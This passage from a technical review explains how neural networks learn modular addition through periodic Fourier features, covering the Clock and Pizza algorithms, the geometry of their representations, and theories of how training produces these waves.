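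They then varied the amount of data, the modulus and the number of layers. With 60 per cent or more of the pairs, the network generalised without delay but still learned the circles. The same happened at p = 401. At p = 53, the networks needed five times the weight decay to generalise.

Nanda and colleagues conclude that every network trained with weight decay that generalised used some variation of the algorithm, but the fit varied. The cosine formula explained 63.9 per cent of the variance in the logits for one network, which was trained on 80 per cent of the pairs and had only two key frequencies. In two-layer transformers it explained 84 to 92 per cent. Nanda and colleagues also trained networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, in place of weight decay. When dropout switched off a fifth of the neurons, the networks used eight or nine frequencies, their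 embeddings were not concentrated in a few waves, and the formula explained 71 to 74 per cent. These networks still got about 99.6 per cent of the unseen pairs right.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates its hidden state, a list of numbers, after each one. It has no attention heads to multiply waves together. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Rangamani (2025) trained a recurrent network with a hidden state of 256 numbers and tanh activations on 30 per cent of the table for p = 113.

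The frequencies 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54 dominated every part of this network. The input and output layers had separate weights, so they did not have to use the same frequencies. The final hidden state contained waves in a + b at all six frequencies, with relative fit errors of 0.3 to 1.7 per cent.

Removing a single frequency from the output layer left accuracy at 99.4 per cent or more. Rangamani then removed them one after another:

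| Frequencies removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 47 | 100% |
| 47, 29 | 100% |
| 47, 29, 54 | 87.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6 | 28.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6, 15 | 6.2% |
| All six | 0.885% |

The last figure is 1/113, exactly chance. The upper rows are compatible with the finding that every key frequency matters in the transformer, because Nanda and colleagues measured loss, not accuracy. Loss rises as soon as the margin shrinks, while accuracy falls only when a wrong answer scores higher than the right one. A network with more frequencies than it needs can therefore lose one and still answer correctly.

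### Plain networks

Networks without attention or recurrence also learn waves, but often many more of them. In Swaroop's networks with 256 ReLU neurons and p = 97, about 233 neurons had one clearly dominant frequency, and those frequencies were spread over the whole range from 1 to 48. Switching off the other neurons changed accuracy by only 0.0004. Replacing all the weights with ideal waves kept accuracy above 99.9 per cent. This is a stricter test than checking that the waves fit the weights well, because the network has to produce its answers from the ideal waves alone.

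Tanh networks failed this test. They had just as many periodic neurons and got 99.6 per cent of the unseen pairs right, but their rebuilt versions scored 0.8 per cent. Their output phases either matched the sum of the input phases or were off by half a turn. The rebuilt versions probably failed because tanh changes sign with its input, so without biases a neuron's contributions to the right answer cancel over the table, much as they did when He and colleagues replaced ReLU with x³. A network can therefore have periodic weights without the usual formula describing how it uses them.

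In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) compared architectures using 20 per cent of the table for p = 97. In a transformer, the five strongest frequencies held 98.5 per cent of the embedding's energy (its total squared strength). In networks without attention, they held 74.7 per cent with GELU neurons and 75.6 per cent with ReLU. If the energy were spread evenly across all frequencies, five would hold about 10 per cent, so all three embeddings were strongly periodic.

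Manir and Rupa suggest that attention encourages the network to use fewer frequencies. Their evidence is thin, because they analysed only one network of each kind and trained the transformer with a different optimiser and weight decay from the others. One of the transformer's five "frequencies" was also zero, which is a constant and not a wave. The comparison covers only the embedding spectrum, which is the first step of the procedure, so it doesn't show that the three networks use their waves in the same way.

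In Manir and Rupa's other experiments, plain four-layer GELU networks failed to generalise in all five runs at one setting, which they take as a sign that deeper networks need stabilising. But with wider layers, a higher learning rate and less weight decay, the same design generalised in all five runs, 4.3 times as fast as ReLU. Doubling the best weight decay stopped the GELU networks from fitting even the training pairs. A failure to find the algorithm in some architecture may therefore be due more to the training settings than to the architecture.

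Waves can also appear when addition is only part of the task. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that one neuron in the second layer of a transformer trained on compositional arithmetic closely matches Gromov's formula at frequency 11. This suggests that the same kind of circuit can form inside a larger calculation, although one neuron isn't enough to show how the whole network adds.

### Networks that draw the answer

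A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained such models to add modulo 23. The letters A to W stand for 0 to 22, and the model receives pictures of two letters and must draw the letter for their sum.

In the simplest version, each letter always has the same picture. The attention weights and the vectors they multiply both varied mainly at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. At the input to the hidden layer, products of a wave in a and a wave in b had largely replaced waves in a or b alone, as the circle algorithm requires.

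This model has no logits, so it has no neuron-to-logit map to give the directions u_k and v_k. Kim and colleagues instead estimated them from the activations when the model received the correct picture in the answer's place. Waves in a + b explained 87 to 96 per cent of the variance along these directions. This test is less independent than the original one because Kim and colleagues used the correct answer to help choose the directions, whereas the original took them from the output weights alone.

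They then used 256 different handwritten pictures of each letter. The original design no longer generalised, even with wider layers. It generalised again after they added a layer before the attention layer. The new layer sorted the pictures into clusters by letter, and accuracy on unseen pairs reached 94 per cent.

To find out when this model does its arithmetic, Kim and colleagues interrupted the drawing process, replaced the unfinished answer with a noisy picture of a wrong letter and let the model continue. When they did this early, the model often corrected the letter, but from step 20 of 50 it never did. The activations lost their concentration in a few frequencies at about the same time. Across several moduli and two sets of characters, the step at which this concentration fell fastest accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in the step at which correction failed.

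Kim and colleagues conclude that the model calculates first and refines the picture afterwards. The timing is consistent with this, but it doesn't prove that the loss of the waves causes the failure, because later steps also start with less noise. The wrong letter is then easier to see, and less of the picture is left to change.

### Did the analyst supply the waves?

Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a sum of waves, so a Fourier transform will always return waves. A sceptic could say that Nanda and colleagues found waves because they chose to describe the network that way.

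One reply comes from the symmetry of the task. *Short Remark on the (subjective) mathematical ‘naturalness’ of the Nanda—Lieberum addition* points out that the one-hot inputs amount to two functions on the residues: f, which is 1 at a and 0 elsewhere, and g, which is 1 at b and 0 elsewhere. The right output is a function that is 1 at a + b. This is the convolution of the two inputs,

(f ∗ g)(c) = Σ f(x) g(c − x), with x running over all residues.

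The only nonzero term has x = a and c − x = b, so the sum is 1 when c = a + b and 0 otherwise. Computing the sum directly combines values from across both lists, whereas the Fourier transform lets each frequency be handled separately. At frequency k, f has the coefficient e^(−iw_k a) and g has e^(−iw_k b). Their product is e^(−iw_k(a + b)), the coefficient of the right answer. The Fourier transform is essentially the only change of basis that turns every convolution into separate multiplications like this.

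By this argument, waves are the natural way to represent the task, but a network need not use them, and one that memorises its examples does not. Showing that a particular network uses waves requires evidence from that network, which the ablations provide. If waves were only the analyst's notation, removing five frequencies should do roughly the same damage whichever five were chosen. In the transformer, removing the five key frequencies ruins performance, while removing all the others improves it.

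Rangamani first found the recurrent network's six frequencies by Fourier analysis, then examined its weights with singular value decomposition as a further check. This method splits any matrix into separate patterns, ordered by strength, without assuming that they are sines or cosines. In the output layer, 12 patterns were enough for perfect accuracy. Their Fourier transforms showed that they fell into six pairs, each dominated by one of the six frequencies. A circle needs a pair of patterns because a point on it has two coordinates.

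The separation was less clean in the embedding, where the strongest pattern mixed frequencies 47 and 29, and in some other training runs, where the output patterns also mixed frequencies. This may be a limit of the method, because singular value decomposition cannot separate patterns that are equally strong. It can show that a network uses few dimensions, but Rangamani still needed the Fourier transform to recognise those dimensions as circles.

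## Whether all networks combine the angles in the same way

Networks of very different designs learn to do modular addition with periodic features, but researchers disagree about whether they all combine these features in the same way. The answer matters for the universality hypothesis, which holds that networks trained separately on the same data develop similar internal structures. If the hypothesis is true, an explanation of one network should apply to others. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that a small change to a transformer can switch it from one algorithm for modular addition to another.

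### The Clock and the Pizza

Both algorithms start by placing a and b on a circle at the angles w_k a and w_k b. Zhong and colleagues gave the name "Clock" to the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described. The Clock multiplies the coordinates of the two points to get the point at angle w_k(a + b), and the logit for c is cos(w_k(a + b − c)), however far apart a and b are. On this account, the attention layer does the multiplying, because its weights depend on the inputs and multiply vectors that also depend on them.

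The Pizza averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, at

cos(w_k(a − b)/2) × (cos(w_k(a + b)/2), sin(w_k(a + b)/2)).

On a clock face, the midpoints of 1 and 3 and of 12 and 4 both lie in the direction of 2. The midpoint of 7 and 9 lies opposite, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and all three midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. Every sum has a line like this through the centre, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza.

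Since each line has two ends, the network must treat opposite directions alike. Absolute values do this, and two ReLU neurons can compute one, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is within 0.17 of cos 2t, so a few absolute values roughly double the angle of the midpoint. The resulting logit is approximately

|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| × cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the Pizza's weakness. On the clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, but the two pairs sum to 8 and 10, so the midpoint gives no information about the answer. More circles don't fully solve the problem if p is 12, because 1 and 7 are opposite on every circle with an odd frequency, and the circles with even frequencies give the same score to the correct answer, 8, and to 2.

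When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another. The main Pizza network in Zhong and colleagues' paper adds modulo 59 with frequencies 3, 17 and 44. For 30 + 4, the factor is only 0.03 at frequency 17, but 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44. If the three circles count equally, 34 still gets the highest score, but by a margin of only about 0.07, compared with 1.06 when a and b are equal.

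Zhong and colleagues checked this by removing everything from the embedding except one circle. The network then got 32.8 per cent of all pairs right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent right, although a footnote in the paper gives 99.7 per cent for the same three.

The network also dealt with this problem more directly, through three extra circles in its embedding, each at double the frequency of one of the main ones. These circles supported the right answer for nearly opposite points. Yip and colleagues later found the same correction in the input weights of individual neurons. Removing the extra circles from the finished network lowered accuracy only from 100 to 99.7 per cent, but they mattered more early in training. In one run, removing such a circle after 600 epochs lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 per cent.

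### The evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained on 80 per cent of the table for p = 59. One had ordinary trainable attention, and the other had constant attention, which gives both inputs the same fixed weight and so can only add them. They defined two metrics to tell the algorithms apart automatically.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to changes in the two embeddings. For a triple (a, b, c), one calculates the gradient of the logit for c with respect to the embedding of a and with respect to the embedding of b. Their cosine similarity is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The metric is the average similarity over many triples, and Zhong and colleagues used 100 random ones. A network that uses only the sum of the embeddings scores 1. For the Clock formula on a single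 circle, the similarity is cos(w_k(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs.

Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the right answer depends on a − b. It is the standard deviation of that logit among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. It ranges from 0 to 1, and is near 0 if the difference almost determines the logit, as in the Pizza, and near 1 if the logit depends little on the difference.

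| | Constant attention | Trainable attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Zhong and colleagues also isolated each main circle of the constant-attention network and compared its logits with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The formulas are so similar that the Clock formula would explain about 80 per cent even if the logits followed the Pizza formula exactly. The 75 per cent is therefore not evidence that the network partly uses the Clock method.

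Both metrics have weaknesses. Constant attention adds the embeddings before the first nonlinear step, apart from a skip connection that carries b separately, so a high gradient symmetricity is largely a consequence of the design. Distance irrelevance is a ratio, so it does not show how much the logits vary overall. In a perfect Clock, all the correct logits are equal and the ratio would be zero divided by zero. In a real network that resembles a Clock, the metric therefore reflects the ways the network departs from a perfect one.

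Zhong and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of attention in different proportions. As the share of trainable attention rose, one-layer transformers changed from Pizza-like to Clock-like, and wider networks needed a larger share to change. They suggest that widening a network makes its linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number. Some networks had intermediate scores and may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

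A network with trainable attention can learn a Pizza instead of a Clock. After several attempts with a width of 1,024, Zhong and colleagues found a network with fully trainable attention that had a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, which makes it a Pizza by their definition. In another run with trainable attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

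This comparison left out most of the networks because their embeddings did not form clean circles. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers passed the test for circles, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The other networks' embeddings formed lines or looping curves. McCracken and colleagues attribute these shapes to plotting waves of two different frequencies against each other, so these networks may use the same kind of features as those with circles.

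### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem applies when the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factors, such as 91 = 7 × 13. Each number from 0 to 90 then has a unique pair of remainders modulo 7 and 13.

To add 45 and 56 modulo 91, one can therefore add their remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately. Modulo 7 they are 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Modulo 13 they are 6 and 4, which add up to 10. The numbers with remainder 3 modulo 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those with remainder 10 modulo 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each of these sets is a coset. The only number below 91 in both is 10, which is the right answer, since 45 + 56 = 101 = 91 + 10.

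Some waves have the same value at every number in an exact coset. With a modulus of 66, a wave of frequency 11 makes one full turn every six numbers, so it has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60. With a modulus of 67, which is prime, the same wave is about 5 degrees short of a full turn after six numbers. Its values at 0, 6 and 12 are nearly equal, and they drift further apart with each step of six. An approximate coset is a run of numbers linked by such steps. A ReLU neuron whose input is this wave is active on 33 numbers, those within 16 steps of 0 in either direction.

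In the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, each frequency cluster gives high scores to the numbers in an approximate coset that contains the answer. When the clusters' scores are added, the number that scores high in every cluster has the highest total. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6, so only 2 gets a positive score from both. The number of frequencies needed for a good margin grows roughly as the logarithm of p, much as the number of factors does in the exact theorem.

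When McCracken and colleagues trained 5,000 networks to add modulo 66, every architecture learned the frequencies that produce exact cosets more often than other frequencies, which suggests a bias toward exact cosets. But networks often learned only one such frequency alongside others that don't divide the modulus, and the exact theorem requires more than one exact coset. Neurons at the two kinds of frequency also behaved in much the same way, which led McCracken and colleagues to the approximate version.

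The definition of an approximate coset sets no limit on how long the run of numbers can be, so the positive part of any wave is one. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every sinusoidal function satisfies their theorem about where neurons are active. Their evidence therefore mainly supports the claim that neurons compute waves. They tested this claim by replacing the neurons' inputs with fitted waves in plain networks and transformers with one to four layers. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent for a wide range of learning rates and weight decays.

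This unification also leaves room for the original distinction. McCracken and colleagues compare it to two programs that carry out the same search with different data structures, and they accept that networks may compute their features with "very different pizza or clock circuits". (They conjecture that approximate cosets will also explain how networks learn other groups, partly because other researchers have found exact cosets in networks that combine permutations.)

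### Discs and tori

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that the circuits themselves are the same. They treat each frequency cluster as one shape. For p = 59 there are 3,481 pairs (a, b), and each pair gives every neuron in the cluster a preactivation, which is its input before the ReLU. In a cluster of m neurons, each pair is therefore a point in m dimensions, and the 3,481 points together form the shape.

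The shape of the cloud depends on the neurons' phases. A simple neuron with the same phase for both inputs has the preactivation

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = cos φ × (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ × (sin wa + sin wb).

The two brackets are the same for every neuron in the cluster, and only φ varies. All m preactivations are therefore linear combinations of two numbers, so the table of preactivations has rank 2. Those two numbers are twice the coordinates of the midpoint in the Pizza algorithm, and these midpoints fill a disc.

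If the phases for a and b are independent, the preactivations are mixtures of four numbers, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb, and the rank is 4. The first two numbers give a position on a circle for a, and the last two give one for b. The set of all pairs of positions is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding the two cosines and adding the two sines flattens the torus into the disc.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved a theorem that assumes every neuron is simple and the phases for a and b follow the same continuous distribution. Under these assumptions, the Clock's circle cannot appear in the first layer's preactivations, because a simple neuron contains no product of a wave in a and a wave in b. The theorem therefore excludes the Clock only if the neurons are simple, which has to be tested by experiment.

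To test this, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a cloud of points varies most, to the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of a Clock and a Pizza. In the clusters they examined, two components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in both networks, and both clouds were discs. A plain network that adds the embeddings also had a disc. In a network that concatenates the embeddings, joining them end to end in one longer list, four components each explained about 25 per cent of the variance, as expected for a torus.

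They then trained 703 networks of each of the four designs and recorded which pair (a, b) activated each neuron most strongly. If a neuron's two phases are equal, this pair should have a = b. Most neurons were on or near the diagonal where this holds in both kinds of transformer, but not in the networks that concatenate. On a standard measure of the distance between distributions, the two kinds of transformer were 0.02 to 0.03 apart, a small but statistically significant difference. The networks that add and those that concatenate were 0.26 to 0.29 apart.

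For deeper networks, they used Betti numbers, which count the holes in a shape. The first number counts separate pieces, the second counts loops and the third counts enclosed hollows:

| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Hollows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A program estimates the numbers from a finite set of points by joining points at gradually increasing distances and recording which holes persist. In networks with one to three hidden layers, the points in the first layer usually formed a disc in both kinds of transformer and in the networks that add, and a torus in the networks that concatenate. In later layers they formed discs or circles. The method can miss a small hole, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute the apparent discs that they checked in the logits to this.

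These shapes partly follow from the network designs. A network that adds the embeddings applies the same weights to both, so their phases are equal, while concatenation provides separate weights and lets the phases differ. Constant attention is close to plain addition. The disc is more informative when it appears in transformers with trainable attention, because they could have multiplied the embeddings before this layer.

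### What a shared disc leaves open

The trainable-attention network has a disc, but the earlier findings about that network still stand. Zhong and colleagues found that its correct logits depended little on a − b. When they kept only one circle, the network's accuracy still did not depend on a − b, and with three circles it got every pair right. A first-layer disc alone does not explain these results, because nearly opposite pairs lie close to the centre of the disc, where their sums are hard to tell apart.

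The answer to this question may depend on the last one per cent of the variance, because the main signal almost disappears near the centre, where a weak one can determine the network's output. In the constant-attention transformer that Yip and colleagues analysed, the weak second wave made the full logits fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula. When they kept only the part of the logits that comes from the absolute value in ReLU, the Pizza formula fit better, explaining 99 per cent of the variance compared with 85 per cent for the Clock formula.

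This finding also makes output formulas an unreliable test. A network can average the points, as in the Pizza, and then correct the result until its logits look like those of a Clock, so high distance irrelevance does not prove that a network multiplies.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found some direct evidence of multiplication in the trainable-attention networks, where a few first-layer neurons combined a simple wave with a wave in a + b, which requires products of the inputs. They describe attention as a weak nonlinearity. Nanda and colleagues had likewise traced products to attention at only two of five key frequencies. A related abstract, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, reports that both kinds of transformer contain Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like terms in later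 layers and in the logits. On this evidence, the networks thought to use the Clock method mostly use the Pizza method, with some multiplication.

It is less clear how much the multiplication matters. McCracken and colleagues replaced first-layer neurons with simple waves in networks that included transformers with trainable attention, and accuracy often stayed at 100 per cent, so many networks don't need the products to get the answer right. But removing the products could shrink the margin on nearly opposite pairs without lowering accuracy.

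Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recalculated the two older metrics, using every triple instead of a random sample for gradient symmetricity. Neither metric separated the two kinds of transformer in every case. The distributions of distance irrelevance were fairly close, 0.21 apart on the same distance measure as before, but those of gradient symmetricity were 0.78 apart. In their table, they classify the second figure as a very strong difference, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the transformers are "very close to each other under all metrics".

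The Betti numbers are weaker evidence for a single algorithm than the ranks are. A disc has the same Betti numbers as a solid ball or any other shape in one piece without holes. In *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues conclude that the circuits are equivalent representations because their topology and geometry are equivalent. But two networks with equivalent representations can still process the same disc differently in later layers.

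Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm. McCracken and colleagues refer to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description: the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and how its parts carry out that procedure. All these networks solve the same problem and follow the same general procedure, which is to place the numbers on a few circles, score the answers on each circle, and add up the scores. They differ in how their parts carry it out. The networks that concatenate have a torus where the others have a disc, and some transformers multiply in the attention layer while others cannot.

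Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the disc and the torus as one family because the disc is a flattened torus. They suggest that every design computes the same map from the torus of input pairs to the circle of sums. But any network that places both the inputs and their sum on circles has to compute that map, so this comes close to restating the task. Flattening also brings pairs of nearly opposite angles together at the centre of the disc, whereas the torus keeps them apart.

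The right level of description therefore depends on what the explanation is for. Knowing the shared procedure is enough to predict that a new network will have a few key frequencies. To predict which sums it will get wrong when someone removes a circle, we also need to know how it combines the angles. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) uses both descriptions. It cites the Clock and the Pizza as evidence that several algorithms exist for one task, and the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem as a framework that unifies them.

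## How training produces the waves

A network can fit its training examples in many ways, and most of them involve no waves. Even a two-layer network that squares its neurons' inputs can memorise the table, as Edelman, Morwani and colleagues (2023) note in *Where Do Features Come From?*. Yet gradient descent repeatedly produces neurons with one frequency each. Some explanations describe the kind of solution that training with a penalty on large weights leads to. Others trace the weights from their random start to show why one frequency in each neuron outgrows the rest.

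### The largest margin

The margin theorem of Depen Morwani and colleagues describes the network with the largest margin on its worst input pair, among all networks whose weights stay within a size limit. It bears on the end point of training because, if the loss includes a penalty on the size of the weights, the margin of the weights that minimise the total loss approaches this maximum as the penalty shrinks to zero. Gradient descent need not reach those weights.

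The measure of size is the L2,3 norm. If u and v are a neuron's input weights for a and b, and w its output weights, the norm adds up over all neurons

(‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + ‖w‖²)^(3/2).

This choice suits neurons that square their input. Doubling all of such a neuron's weights multiplies both its effect on the logits and this measure of their size by eight. A fixed total of this measure therefore gives the same total cosine score, however the network divides it among neurons and frequencies.

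The case p = 7 shows why every frequency then appears. Suppose the budget allows a score of 1 for the right answer. With frequency 1 alone, the seven answers' scores sum to zero, so the six wrong answers average −1/6 and the average gap between right and wrong is 7/6, or 1.17. The smallest gap is only 0.38. Dividing the budget equally between frequencies 1 and 2 leaves the average gap at 1.17 and raises the smallest to 0.80. With equal shares for all three frequencies, every wrong answer scores exactly −1/6, so the smallest gap is also 1.17. No division can do better, because the smallest gap cannot exceed the average. The rest of the proof shows that no neuron of another shape gives a larger average gap for the same budget.

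Edelman and colleagues trained squaring networks with this penalty on the whole table for p = 23 and p = 71. The margin approached the predicted maximum, and each neuron's weights approached a pure wave.

Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights instead. Doubling a squaring neuron's weights then quadruples its penalty but still multiplies its contribution by eight, which favours a few large neurons and removes the reason for equal shares. Ordinary weight decay is the matching penalty for ReLU neurons, but the theorem does not cover them. Edelman and colleagues trained a ReLU network modulo 71 with ordinary weight decay, and its neurons concentrated on single frequencies without becoming smooth waves. The prediction that every frequency appears also fails for the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed, which relied on five of its 56 frequencies. The theorem also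 assumes training on the whole table, so it does not explain how a network generalises from part of the table to the rest.

### Competition inside each neuron

He and colleagues instead study how the weights change during training. They assume neurons that square their input, the whole table as training data and very small starting weights. At first, the network gives every answer nearly the same probability. While this holds, each neuron's gradient is independent of the other neurons, and the frequencies within a neuron don't affect one another.

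Random starting weights contain every frequency. For one frequency in one neuron, let α be its amplitude in the input weights and β its amplitude in the output weights. Let D be the misalignment, which is twice the input phase minus the output phase. (Addition on a circle requires D = 0.) The three quantities approximately follow

dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D.

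The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its equations for the two phases give a plus. With either sign, D moves towards zero from almost any starting value. While D is more than 90 degrees, its cosine is negative and the amplitudes shrink, so a badly misaligned frequency takes longer to grow. Once D is small, both amplitudes grow, which brings D to zero faster.

The growth also speeds up with size. When the phases match, α settles near √2 times β, and the second equation becomes dβ/dt = 2pβ². If one of two aligned frequencies starts 10 per cent larger than the other, then by the time it has grown a hundredfold, the other has grown only tenfold. The ratio between them has risen from 1.1 to 11, so a small initial advantage leaves the neuron with one dominant frequency.

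He et al. call this a lottery ticket mechanism, in which each frequency's ticket is its starting amplitude and misalignment. They prove only that if all frequencies in a neuron start with the same amplitude, the one with the smallest misalignment wins with a probability that approaches 1 as p grows. For unequal amplitudes, they rely on simulations, in which a larger amplitude and a smaller misalignment both help a frequency win.

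The theory also explains why the finished network has evenly spread phases and uses every frequency. If the starting phases are random and evenly spread, they remain evenly spread after alignment, which cancels the unwanted terms. The winning frequency is determined separately in each neuron, so a wide network covers all the frequencies by chance, without needing any pressure towards a larger margin. With 512 neurons and the 11 frequencies of p = 23, each frequency gets about 47 neurons on average.

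These equations hold only while the network's answers are still close to uniform. The squaring activation is also a poor guide to practice, since He and colleagues report that it often makes training unstable because a few neurons with well-aligned phases grow so fast that the others never catch up. ReLU networks train well but separate the frequencies only approximately. A ReLU neuron that starts with a single frequency k picks up small amounts of the multiples of k, and the gradient pushes it towards the r-th multiple at most about 1/r² as strongly as towards k. This agrees roughly with the near-square waves that Swaroop found in ReLU networks, where the wave at 3k reached 0.22 times the main amplitude and the one at 5k reached 0.07.

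### Three stages of grokking

The competition ends less cleanly when the network sees only part of the table. He et al. trained 512 ReLU neurons on 75 per cent of the table for p = 23, with a weight decay of 2, and divided the run into three stages according to the forces acting in each.

The first stage is memorisation, which ends at about step 2,200. The loss gradient dominates, the weights grow quickly, and the frequencies in each neuron all grow, but at different speeds. This produces a "perturbed Fourier solution", in which one frequency is already the largest but the others remain large enough to fit the training pairs. Accuracy on unseen pairs is about 70 per cent because the network applies the same weights to both numbers, so if it has memorised 3 + 8, it also gets 8 + 3 right. It fails on every unseen pair whose reverse is also missing from the training data.

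The network first memorises the training pairs whose mirror images are also in the training set. By about step 1,000, it has learned these but gets every other training pair wrong, including some it had guessed correctly at the start. It learns the rest later.

In the second stage, the loss gradient still enlarges the leading frequency, which supports many training pairs at once, while weight decay removes the weaker frequencies. The loss on unseen pairs drops sharply. From about step 10,000, the training loss is so small that only weight decay has much effect. The weights shrink, and accuracy on unseen pairs rises slowly to 100 per cent.

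The weights here keep growing until the second stage ends, whereas in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, the sum of the squared weights was already falling while the circuit formed. The order of events seems to be more general than how the size of the weights changes.

### Waves from the statistics of the table

Wang and colleagues reach similar equations without first assuming that waves matter. They begin with simple statistics of the training data, such as how often each answer occurs with each b when a is fixed. If a = 3, the answer is always b + 3, so the table that links b to the answer shifts every number by three places. Every other value of a also gives a shift, and when the weights are small, these shifts determine the main part of the gradient.

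Some patterns are only multiplied by a constant, ω, when shifted by one. Shifting such a pattern p times multiplies it by ω^p, but it also brings every number back to its starting place, so ω^p must be 1. The patterns that satisfy this are exactly the waves with whole-number frequencies. Since every shift only multiplies each wave by a constant, the main part of the gradient acts on each frequency separately.

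Weight decay then acts as a survival threshold. In the simplest case, a frequency has matching phases and the same amplitude r in all three sets of weights (one for a, one for b and one for the answer). It follows

dr/dt = Cr² − λr,

where λ is the weight decay and C is a positive constant. The frequency grows only if r starts above λ/C. Below that, it fades. A neuron with no frequency above the threshold dies out, and in the others the first frequency to take off becomes dominant. In a network of 2,000 GELU neurons trained modulo 113, most neurons did shrink to nearly zero, and those that grew had one strong frequency each.

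Wang and colleagues also compared the simplified equations with real training from the same starting weights, for p = 7 and 50 neurons. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted it correctly for 93 per cent of these, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing among the three possible frequencies. The test is small, but few of these theories have been tested on predictions about individual neurons.

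The method can also predict features other than waves. XOR compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes 1 wherever they differ. For XOR on the numbers from 0 to 63, the statistics are not shifts, and the patterns they leave unchanged are lists of +1 and −1 called the Hadamard basis. The neurons that grew during training on XOR each had weights concentrated on one of these patterns.

When some training answers are random, the loss on those examples falls faster at first than the loss on the correct ones. This happens because two examples reinforce each other early in training if they share an input number and an answer. Two correct examples never share both, because 3 + b, for instance, gives a different answer for every b. With a tenth of the answers random and the whole table used for training, a random example has on average about two others that reinforce it, and a correct one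 has about 0.2.

The main part of the gradient comes from the curvature of the activation function at zero. Tanh has no curvature there, so tanh networks should generalise poorly. They did in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, but Swaroop's tanh networks generalised almost perfectly. Biases may explain the difference, because they can move a neuron to a part of the curve that bends. Swaroop's networks had biases and those of Wang and colleagues did not. Training the same tanh network with and without biases would test this explanation.

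### Two general theories of feature learning

Two theories from 2025 treat modular addition as a special case. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin and colleagues assume that the starting weights are extremely small, so most neurons begin dormant, with almost no effect on the output. In their account, training alternates between two steps. First, dormant neurons turn towards whichever feature would most reduce the remaining error, until one becomes active. Then the active neurons adjust together to minimise the loss, which changes the error that the dormant neurons respond to.

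For squaring networks that add modulo p, this rule predicts that frequencies appear one after another, starting with the strongest in the input encoding. One-hot inputs contain every frequency equally, so the rule predicts no order for them, and the starting weights must determine it. The rule makes a sharp prediction for other encodings, unlike the lottery account for one-hot inputs.

Tian's *A Framework on Dynamics of Feature Emergence and Delayed Generalization* also divides grokking into three stages. In the first, the output layer fits the training data using the outputs of a hidden layer that is still nearly random. In the second, weight decay causes the gradient to carry useful information about the labels, and each hidden neuron independently learns to increase an energy function whose maxima are the useful features. In the third, the neurons interact, and the gradient shifts towards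 features the network hasn't learned yet.

He et al. note that Tian's account resembles their own three stages, but the two accounts differ on the first stage. In Tian's, the hidden layer has learned almost nothing when the network has just memorised its data, whereas in He et al.'s the winning frequencies are already visible.

### Structure before accuracy

Swaroop's rebuilding test, which replaces a network's weights with ideal waves, bears directly on this disagreement. The networks trained on 30 per cent of the table, and these were the average accuracies on unseen pairs over 15 random seeds:

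| Wrong training answers | Trained network, end of training | Rebuilt, end of training | Rebuilt, at memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.98% | 99.9% | 85.2% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% | 84.0% |
| 20% | 5.2% | 98.5% | 78.0% |
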